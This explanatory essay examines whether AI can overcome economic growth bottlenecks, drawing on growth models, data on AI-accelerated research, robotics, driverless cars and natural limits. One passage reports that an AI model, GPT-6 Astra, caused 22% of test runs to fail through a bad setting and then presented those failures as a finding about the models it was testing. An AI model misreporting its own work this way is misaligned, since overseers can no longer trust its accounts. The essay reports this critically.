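Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human code review has become a bottleneck.

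A broader measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI labour were unlimited but the other tasks still needed people, a 26% share would raise the maximum in Tadepalli's formula to only 1.8 times L at σ = 0.5. The formula leaves out work that people and AI do together, which probably accounts for much of the current gain.

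In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and compute may also become a tighter limit.

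### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR's analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

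Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra gets a four- to ninefold gain in labour, which she raises to about tenfold because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

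The result depends on Cotra's choice of σ. The table shows the effect that a twelvefold gain in labour would have if experimental compute stayed on its old trend. It gives labour and experiments equal weight, as Cotra does, and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| σ between researchers and experiments | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × | 1.0 × |
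| 0.3 | 1.3 × | 1.2 × |
| 0.5 | 1.8 × | 1.4–1.6 × |
| 1 | 3.5 × | 2.2–2.6 × |

METR's central estimate of 2 lies between the last two rows, and its full range is consistent with every value of σ in the table except zero. If AI has sped up progress, researchers and experiments can't be the perfect complements that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. A substantial compute bottleneck is still possible. The staff's figure may also be too high. In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, the median answer was fourfold, which would give an overall pace of only 1.5 to 1.7 times even at σ = 1.

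AI progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each one-point rise in an index of AI capability must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising. They published these estimates before METR's assessment, and both the 15% and 9% figures are very uncertain.

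The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI companies can train models on such tasks with little human help, and many tasks in AI research are of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep getting faster at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter for the rest of the economy.

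## What growth models say if AI can do every task

AI companies may be able to speed up their own research, but the rest of the economy gains only if better models take over tasks there. Economists who think AI could escape the bottleneck accept that earlier information technologies always left some essential tasks to people. They argue that the limit on growth comes from the tasks machines can't do, so it disappears if AI and robots can do every task.

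### From one pilot to none

Nordhaus explains the difference with an aircraft crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none, as in a drone, makes it infinite. An airline with 1,000 pilots on duty can fly 500 aircraft with two pilots each, or 1,000 with one each. If aircraft fly themselves, the number of pilots no longer limits how many the airline can fly. It still needs aircraft, fuel and runways, which limit air travel, but it can buy more of those as it grows.

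The ceiling formula gives the same result. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, and with freed workers moving to other tasks, output can rise to at most about 27 times its old level if 90% of the economy becomes free, and 720 times if 99% does. This limit disappears only if 100% becomes free.

Making a smaller share free does much less. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a third of the economy becomes free and output rises by about 18%, or 78% if the freed workers move to other work. Jones's summer 2026 version of the argument considers a larger share. In that case, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP still rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, and with the same σ it gives a gain of 138% if workers can move.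 The actual gain would depend on how well former office workers can do the work of nurses or electricians. In either case, Jones concludes, growth accelerates only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

New tasks could also keep people necessary. Nordhaus describes AI learning the tasks of 2016 while new ones appear, such as designing self-driving cars. He thinks superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, because they would also take over the work of automating tasks. Jones and Tonetti avoid this issue by defining tasks broadly, so that tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor.

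### Steady automation and complete automation

In Aghion and colleagues' example of steady automation, machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. With no other technical progress, output per person grows at x/(1−σ) in the long run. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks a year produces 2% growth. After 50 years, people do half of the tasks they did at the start, and after 200 years they do 6%, but growth is still 2% because the same number of workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Capital is spread over more tasks as automation proceeds, so automation raises output only if the economy has more capital per automated task than labour per human task.

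In this model, growth can speed up only if x rises or machines take over the last task. Once they do, output is proportional to the number of machines, and the economy can use part of its output to build more. Suppose each $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, the economy invests 20% of that output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows 3% a year (20% of 40%, minus 5%). If machines never get better, output also grows 3% a year forever, so full automation alone doesn't necessarily cause explosive growth.

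But if machines also become 4% more productive each year, output grows 7% in the first year. After about 17 years, each machine produces twice as much, so investing the same share of output adds machines much faster, and growth reaches 15%. After another 17 years, growth is about 31%.

In this example, growth keeps rising but is always finite. If the extra output also funds more research, machines improve faster as the economy grows, and income in the model can become infinite on a particular date. No real economy can have infinite income, so something outside the model must slow growth before that date. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, Aghion and colleagues' model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

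### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti combine these two possibilities in a simulation that starts in 2020. Tasks are complements with a σ of 0.3, but within any one task a machine can fully replace a person, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A constant share of output goes to research, which adds to a stock of ideas that makes machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

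This loop is weaker than it sounds because ideas get harder to find. Based on the work of Bloom and his colleagues, research spending has to grow 3% a year for the stock of ideas to grow 1% a year. That 1% makes people about 0.5% more productive at their tasks and machines about 4% more productive.

If a machine can do a task at all, it can eventually take it over, even if it does the task inefficiently. Suppose a robot takes 20 hours to do what a nurse does in one. A hospital will still use the robot once the nurse's hourly wage is more than 20 times the robot's hourly cost, and the cost disease pushes wages in that direction.

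Nobody knows whether that is true of every task, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases:

- People keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.
- Machines take over every task at some date, and growth explodes.

They run each case with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March 2026 version. The growth and income figures are for the middle case, but the other two cases look almost the same in the first column for the next 75 years.

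| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
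| Infinite income | not in the middle case | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The slow forecast may imply slightly faster growth than its headline figure. If growth rose evenly from 2% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075, income in 2060 would be only 7% or 8% above the old trend, not the 13% in the forecast. The fast forecast has growth accelerating from 2020, but US productivity growth is still only about 2% a year, so any acceleration on this scale would have to start after 2020.

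The numbers have also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, income in the scenario based on past trends was 19% above trend by 2060. In Jones's slides from May, the gain is about 15%, and growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040 instead of 9.6%. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor discusses a later version with the same 13% and gives that version's σ as 0.2. A lower σ on its own makes bottlenecks tighter, so the faster growth is not the result of looser bottlenecks.

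### How much growth a few human tasks allow

Tasks that always require humans make no visible difference for 75 years, because an economy can grow a great deal before it reaches the limit those tasks set.

By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, people still did 19% of business tasks in 2023 and received 58% of business income. If people eventually do only a share p of tasks, and machines do the rest for free, the most that income per person can rise is

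maximum gain = (19% / p)^(1/(1−σ)) × (1/0.58)^(σ/(1−σ))

The first part arises because people concentrate on fewer tasks, and the second because the tasks that machines already do become free. The table uses σ = 0.3, treats all human tasks as equally important and leaves out improvements in people's own productivity.

| Tasks that people keep forever | Maximum income compared with 2023 | Years to reach it at 2% growth | Years to reach it at 10% growth |
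|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 times | 58 | 12 |
| 5% | 8.5 times | 108 | 22 |
| 3% | 18 times | 145 | 30 |
| 1% | 85 times | 224 | 47 |

The true times would be longer, because growth slows as the economy nears the limit. A permanent bottleneck in 3% of tasks would still allow several decades of growth faster than any on record, if machines could quickly take over the other tasks. For the next few decades, the speed of automation therefore matters more than whether people keep a few tasks forever. If people keep 10% of tasks, though, fast growth would reach the limit within about a decade.

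### When the loop feeds itself

In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero. Whether growth then explodes depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how much of an increase in output comes back as further output through the research loop.

If total output rises by 1%, research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. On past trends, each 1% increase in ideas raises output per person by about 2.9%, once firms have built more machines and automated more tasks. The initial 1% rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of about 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95. If all machines improve like computers, each 1% increase in ideas raises output per person by about 6.2%, and Φ is 2.06.

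When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Φ × (population growth) / (1 − Φ)

With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, that rate is 19% a year. So even Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario eventually leads to growth almost ten times as fast as today's, though it takes far longer than a century to get there. The 19% is very sensitive to both assumptions. It would be 9% at a Φ of 0.90, and zero if the population stopped growing.

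When Φ is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for how long that takes:

years until infinite income = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

For the computer scenario, with a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, the formula gives 23 years. The full simulation gives nearly 40 because automating the weak links takes time.

A small change in its inputs would move the slow scenario across the threshold of Φ = 1. Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which is about 36% in the model. At 38%, Φ would be 1.01. But by the rough formula, an economy with a Φ of 1.01 and 2% growth would take 5,000 years to explode, so whether Φ is slightly above or below 1 makes almost no difference this century.

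### Is the past a good guide?

Coey objects that a growth economist could have written Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago, and that several parts of it may not hold for AI.

One problem with the model is that its single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. When human labour becomes the main cost of a process, automating it can be very profitable. But companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the automation that resulted. So the objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at a bottleneck.

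A model with a single stock of ideas also cannot include a separate loop in which AI improves AI. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this omission matters, at least for software and mathematics. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario partly makes up for it, but only by assuming faster progress from the start.

Coey also doubts that research will stay as difficult as it has been, because AI could help scientists combine earlier work and search for new ideas more efficiently. If research spending had to grow only 2% a year, rather than 3%, to make ideas grow 1%, Φ on past trends would rise from 0.95 to about 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. But starting from 2% growth, the rough formula puts the explosion more than a century away, so easier research would not be enough for fast growth in the next few decades unless automation also sped up.

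His most important suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people at individual tasks, but they take over tasks one after another, in a pattern fitted to the past, with a long tail of difficult ones. A digital worker could take over a large group of tasks at nearly the same time.

The effect on growth could be large. In Aghion and colleagues' formula, the past pace of automation, which halves the number of tasks done by people in about 40 years, adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth at σ = 0.3. If AI halved that number in ten years, it would add 9.9 points, or 8.7 points at σ = 0.2. These figures assume that the economy can build machines fast enough to do the extra work. At today's investment rates it couldn't, so the initial acceleration would be smaller.

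Bayesian Investor expects the faster pace, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link, and predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI.

The point about σ is only partly right, because machines also do different tasks and may improve slowly at some of them. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that all machines improve at the same rate and that production needs no land, energy or minerals. Their forecast is therefore too optimistic about what happens after full automation, even if full automation comes sooner than they predict. Bayesian Investor does expect energy to become a limit.

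The prediction about robots has less support. It assumes that a trend METR measured on computer tasks extends to physical work, and that the remaining problems in robotics are ordinary engineering. If the prediction is right, Jones and Tonetti's own equations would produce much faster growth than they forecast. They and Bayesian Investor disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, rather than about what would follow.

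### More workers, more ideas, more workers

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) makes a broader case for explosive growth. It examines whether AI could make the world economy grow roughly 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now.

The main argument for faster growth is about returns to scale. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can produce twice as much by doing everything twice. If it also doubles its research, its technology improves, so output more than doubles. Growth can then keep speeding up, as long as more output leads to more of every input. For most of history, more output did lead to more workers, because more food meant more people. That stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore the link, because a company can add AI workers by buying more chips.

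Suppose that doubling research eventually makes everything 25% more productive, that machines account for 40% of income and that σ is 1. The table shows how output changes each time the economy doubles the inputs it can buy.

| What the economy can double | Output rises to |
|---|---|
| Machines and research, with a fixed number of people | 1.65 times |
| Machines, research and AI workers that can do everything people do | 2.5 times |
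| The same, but with a fixed supply of land that receives 10% of income | 2.3 times |

In the first row, output rises by less than the inputs, so growth slows. In the other two, output more than doubles, which lets the economy increase its inputs by even more in the next round.

The third row shows that a fixed resource doesn't automatically prevent an explosion, but that result relies on σ being 1. If land and everything else are complements, land takes a growing share of income as the economy expands and eventually limits output, just as human labour did.

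Erdil and Besiroglu add that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. The supply of AI chips has recently more than tripled each year, while the human population grows by less than 1%. Rapid automation could also cause a burst of growth without any feedback loop. If machines took over all but 3% of tasks and brought the 18-fold gain calculated above within 30 years, growth would average 10% a year.

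Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, but are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight physical bottlenecks would be and how fast automation could go. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

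That conclusion is reasonable. The returns-to-scale argument is sound if AI can do nearly everything people do, but it is of little use for predicting growth in the years before then, when bottlenecks matter most.

### Bottlenecks that train their replacements

None of these models explains how machines would learn the hardest tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia offer an answer in *Data-Driven Automation*. When people do a task, they can leave behind data, such as recordings of phone calls, legal files or videos of surgery, which AI companies can use to train machines to do the same task. In the model, machines become more productive at a task as the amount of data grows, but with diminishing returns. For example, it might take four times as much data to make a machine twice as productive.

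In Baumol's model, people have to keep doing an essential task however expensive it becomes, which holds back growth. In this model, their work also keeps producing data about the task. If firms stopped automating, machines would keep getting cheaper relative to workers, as in the cost disease, and data about the remaining human tasks would keep accumulating. Eventually a machine would be the cheaper choice for the next task, so automation can't stop permanently.

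Farboodi and colleagues prove that when tasks are complements, machines end up doing almost everything. The result can fail when tasks are very easy to substitute, because firms then concentrate on the tasks where machines are already good. The other tasks produce little data for machines to learn from, and people may keep doing some of them forever. A low σ therefore makes bottlenecks severe but also helps to remove them.

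Automating every task can take a very long time. With a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks falls more and more slowly. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. If data from one task helps with similar tasks, closely related industries can automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. When tasks are complements, firms also put too little capital into the tasks with the least data, because they ignore how much the resulting data would help everyone later.

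Once the economy can build more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. Wages rise at first but eventually stagnate, because machines take over human tasks as fast as rising productivity makes the remaining tasks more valuable.

The proof is convincing as mathematics, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that, given enough data, machines can become arbitrarily productive at every task. The argument doesn't apply if a task produces no useful data or if customers insist on having a person do it. The model also has no estimated dates, so it doesn't show whether escaping the bottlenecks would take 20 years or 200.

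### Growth that follows computing power

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work if they have enough computing power, and asks what happens to the economy as computing power keeps growing.

He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more and more bottleneck work. Supplementary work is useful or enjoyable, but growth can continue without more of it. Producing energy would be bottleneck work, and live theatre might be supplementary.

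If people had to do the bottleneck work, they would hold back the whole economy, and their wages would rise until it became cheaper to assign computing power to that work instead. The economy therefore ends up automating all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth could take off while people kept many jobs, as long as nothing essential depended on them.

After that, output depends on the sum of computing power and human labour, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose computing power grows 20% a year and the amount of human work stays the same.

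| Work done by computers compared with people | Share of income that goes to people | Economic growth | Loss of output if half of all workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 19.8% | 0.5% |

At that rate it takes about 13 years to get from the first row to the second, and another 13 to get to the third. Growth approaches the growth rate of computing power, and people's share of income approaches zero. Their wages don't have to fall to zero, because they approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer can do an hour of an accountant's work for $10, an accountant can't charge much more than that.

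Restrepo's result is less dramatic than Jones and Tonetti's infinite income because the economy grows only as fast as computing power, so its growth accelerates without limit only if the growth of computing power does. The bottleneck also becomes physical instead of human, because chips, data centres and power stations still have to be built. The current growth in computing power started from a tiny share of the economy. A country can triple its stock of AI chips in a year while they use 1% of its electricity, but not when they use half.

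## Which tasks AI may leave to people or to nature

Restrepo's result depends on computers being able to do every kind of bottleneck work, and in late 2026 they can't. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

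### Robots in factories and homes

Manual work may account for only about an eighth of the economy's costs. Jones puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs, and his simulations start with all labour at about 62% of income, which leaves 12% for manual work. The true figure is probably higher, since many people with desk jobs also lift, fetch and fix things. If AI made cognitive work free and nobody changed jobs, every remaining cost share would double, and manual workers would receive 24% of income.

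Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. If the number of robots keeps growing 9% a year and factory employment stays the same, the world will reach South Korea's current level in about 23 years. Most of these robots repeat set movements in places that engineers have arranged for them.

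Robots that use modern AI can handle more variety, though mostly within a single job. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid robot from Figure placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that robots in trials at Chinese clothing factories separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time for one product and one type of cloth, but they may fail with a fabric they have never handled. The manager of the company that makes them says they still can't run a whole production flow without people.

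Homes are harder because no two are alike. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were not in their training data. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour. This big improvement came from data alone, which supports the idea that recordings of people working can train robots to replace them. But the robots still left the task unfinished in 44% of trials, a failure rate few people would accept from a cleaner.

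For housework, a robot's reliability matters more than its speed, because robots are already cheap to run. The robot maker 1X advertises a home robot for $499 a month, or about $3 an hour if it works 40 hours a week. A household that pays a cleaner $30 an hour would save money even if the robot took ten times as long. But 1X offers remote experts to supervise unfamiliar chores. If a $30-an-hour expert has to help half the time, the robot costs about $18 an hour and saves money only if it takes less than about 1.7 times as long as the cleaner.

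### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best measurements of AI doing physical work in public. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

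California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways even though they drove well on average. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. Another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California imposed the ban on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every city. It had already paused them once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, but its corrections evidently did not work. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt in the latest incidents.

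To return to Californian freeways, the company has to show that its cars can recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. These situations are a tiny part of driving, but a driverless car has to handle them all. Remote staff help when a car gets stuck. If one person can look after 20 cars, driving needs a twentieth of the labour, but the number of helpers still limits the size of the fleet, like the single pilot in Nordhaus's aircraft.

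Driving for pay is also a small part of the economy. Roughly 4 million Americans drive trucks, vans, buses or taxis for a living, about 2.5% of all workers, and their pay is probably a little under 1% of GDP. Most other driving is unpaid, so much of the benefit of automating it would be free time, which GDP leaves out.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines find it easier to do what people find difficult, such as mathematics, than what people do without thinking, such as walking or picking up a cup. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to Restrepo's account of growth. For each task,

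work done = human hours + (computing power used) / α

where α is the amount of computing it takes to replace one hour of human work. Bara assumes that α is far higher for physical tasks than for cognitive ones.

If computing power eventually stops growing, people keep doing part of any essential physical task that would take more computing than exists to automate fully. If computing power grows forever, there is eventually enough to automate any task with a finite α. People then keep a permanent role only if α is infinite for at least one essential task, meaning that no amount of computing would be enough.

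In Bara's numerical example, α is 10^14 operations for an hour of cognitive work and 10^21 for an hour of physical work. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows 22% a year, so machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income.

The dates in Bara's example don't mean much because two of its inputs are far too small. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses that number as the yearly total, which should be about 30 million times larger. The example also includes only a billion hours of labour a year, the work of half a million people. With the correct yearly total and 3.5 billion workers, replacing everyone at the physical α would take about 50 years at Bara's growth rate. It would take a little over eight years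 if computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips has recently. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the robots.

The steady half share for workers also depends on Bara's assumption that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work is 1. Under that assumption, the economy keeps growing about half as fast as computing power, even if people do all the physical work forever. If σ is below 1, as most of the evidence on tasks suggests, the share going to physical workers rises towards 100% and extra computing power eventually adds almost nothing to growth. The paper is right that one essential physical task can keep human labour valuable, but it understates how much that task can slow growth.

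### Judgement on long or unclear work

Nobody has a good estimate of how much work depends on judgement. If a fifth of people's cognitive work is deciding what to do and whether the result is any good, judgement would make up about 10% of the economy's costs.

AI models can now do many of the steps in such work, but they are not trusted to do all of it. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the models' work by the standard for employees. In October, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about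 the models.

The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model that scores 82% can still save a lot of time, but an employee has to find and fix the remaining faults.

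Part of this result comes from how Epoch chooses its tasks. By October it had removed basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group drops every task that AI masters, the models will always fail what is left. The test is good evidence that some judgement still needs people, but it can't show how quickly that part of the work is shrinking.

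Long projects are difficult partly because mistakes compound, as in Kremer's O-ring model. If a project involves 30 decisions and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all of them right only 55% of the time. At 99.5% per decision, that rises to 86%. A model that detects its own mistakes can fix them, which is why Astra's misreading of its failed runs is more worrying than the bad setting that caused them. To remove this bottleneck, AI companies would have to train models on work whose quality becomes clear only much later. So far, progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer at once.

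### Work that customers or the law reserve for people

If customers are paying for a person to do a task, a machine can't remove the bottleneck by doing it better. Phones have long been able to beat the world chess champion, but fans still watch people play.

Live performance is far below 1% of the economy, and in Restrepo's terms it is supplementary work. Care is much larger. The United States spends about 18% of GDP on health, much of it on pay. Patients probably won't insist on a person for all of their care. Salvador cites a review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety and ease of use. The studies covered various kinds of care robot, and the review does not show that humanoids can safely wash or lift someone.

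Even where patients insist on human company, AI can take over caregivers' other work. If a nurse currently spends 40% of a shift with patients and machines take over the other 60%, the nurse can give 2.5 times as many patients the same amount of attention. Further gains require patients to accept less time with a nurse or more time with a machine.

The law reserves other tasks for people, such as judging a case or signing off on a building's design. Legal services are only a little over 1% of US GDP, but a required signature can delay a project worth far more than the signature costs. The size of the bottleneck depends on how much work the law requires a person to do. If a diagnosis takes a doctor 30 minutes, and the law lets AI make it with a five-minute check by the doctor, each doctor can handle six times as many patients. But AI saves no time if the doctor has to repeat the whole examination.

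Where the law requires a person to sign off on a service, legislators can remove the bottleneck without new technology. They may come under pressure to do so as human sign-off becomes the most expensive part of the service. They may also have good reasons to refuse: a defendant, for example, may want a judge who answers to the public, however accurate a machine becomes.

### Land, energy and waiting

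Even if AI replaced every worker, production would still depend on natural inputs. A farm run by robots has the same fields as before, and its wheat takes just as long to ripen. Office workers whose jobs are automated can retrain as nurses, but they can't increase the amount of land or of copper in the ground. The ceiling formula without movement is therefore the right one for natural inputs. The table shows how far output could rise if everything except natural inputs became free, the supply of those inputs stayed fixed and nobody learned to use them better.

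| σ between natural inputs and everything else | Natural inputs start at 10% of costs | Natural inputs start at 5% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 8,000 times |

With a 10% share, an economy growing 10% a year would reach the limit in about ten years if σ were 0.3, and in more than 70 years if σ were 0.75. Land probably receives around 5% of US income, and non-fuel mining accounts for well under 1%. Energy is usually 5% to 10% of GDP, but much of that pays for people and machines, which automation could make cheaper.

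People also learn to get more from the same resources. American farmers harvest about six times as much maize from an acre as they did in 1940. Mining companies can dig up poorer ores when machines make digging cheap, and manufacturers can recycle metals or replace a scarce one. These inputs are slow to improve rather than fixed.

Energy is the least fixed of these natural limits, because robots could build more solar panels and power stations. Sunlight reaching the ground carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. At 2% growth a year, energy use would take more than 400 years to reach that amount. At 30% a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu examined, it would take a little over 30. Natural limits that hardly matter at today's growth rates could therefore end explosive growth within a few decades, unless each unit of output took much less energy to produce.

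Waiting is easy to overlook because it makes up a small share of recorded costs. If a builder spends $400,000 evenly over the year it takes to build a house, about $200,000 is tied up on average. At 6% interest, that adds $12,000, or 3% of what the builder spends. But robots working around the clock would still have to wait for concrete to harden, and doctors would still need two years to find out whether patients survive that long.

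Waiting doesn't limit how many houses or drug trials can proceed at once. An economy with enough machines and patients could run ten times as many trials and get ten times as many results a year, after the same delay. Waiting slows progress much more when each step depends on the last. Suppose a line of research needs five experiments in a row, each taking two years, plus a year of analysis and planning for each. If AI makes the analysis and planning instant, the research takes 10 years instead of 15. Any further gain has to come from shorter experiments, such as trials that measure an early sign of recovery instead of survival, or from predictions good enough to skip some experiments.

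### When buyers go around a bottleneck

A task that stays slow can also become less of a bottleneck if people buy a substitute, such as a recording of Baumol's quintet instead of a concert ticket.

A standard formula for labour demand shows how much difference this makes. If the prices of other inputs stay the same,

effective elasticity = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the slow task's share of the cost of a product, and σ measures how easily the producer can replace that task with other inputs. The last term, η (eta), is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the product's price rises 1%. When the effective elasticity is above 1, a rise in the cost of the task reduces total spending on it.

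Suppose players' wages are 80% of the cost of a concert and σ is low, at 0.1, because a quintet needs five players. If listeners have no alternative and η is 0.5, the effective elasticity is 0.42. A 1% rise in wages then increases spending on musicians by about 0.6%, which is the cost disease. If listeners can switch to recordings and η is 2, the effective elasticity is 1.62, and the same rise reduces that spending by about 0.6%, even though the concert is just as hard to automate.

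The cost disease also strengthens this escape. As the other inputs get cheaper, the slow task makes up more of the product's cost, so s moves towards 1 and the effective elasticity moves towards η. Buyers' willingness to accept substitutes then matters more than the producer's ability to automate.

So far, buyers have not switched away from slow-growing industries enough to overcome Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus's results imply an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.7 between US industries. However, his data mostly capture switching between existing products, while the biggest shifts away from slow tasks come from new ones. As a slow task gets more expensive, inventors have more reason to look for a product that avoids it. For example, builders could make houses in factories, where robots work well, instead of waiting for robots that can work on muddy building sites. Waymo's passengers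 can still cross a city on ordinary streets, though the trip may take longer.

Today's spending can therefore mislead in both directions. In 1900, domestic service was one of the largest occupations in Britain and the United States. Families later bought washing machines, vacuum cleaners and ready-made clothes instead, and did the remaining work themselves. The economy did not have to wait for a machine that could do all of a maid's work, though the size of the occupation in 1900 might have suggested that it would.

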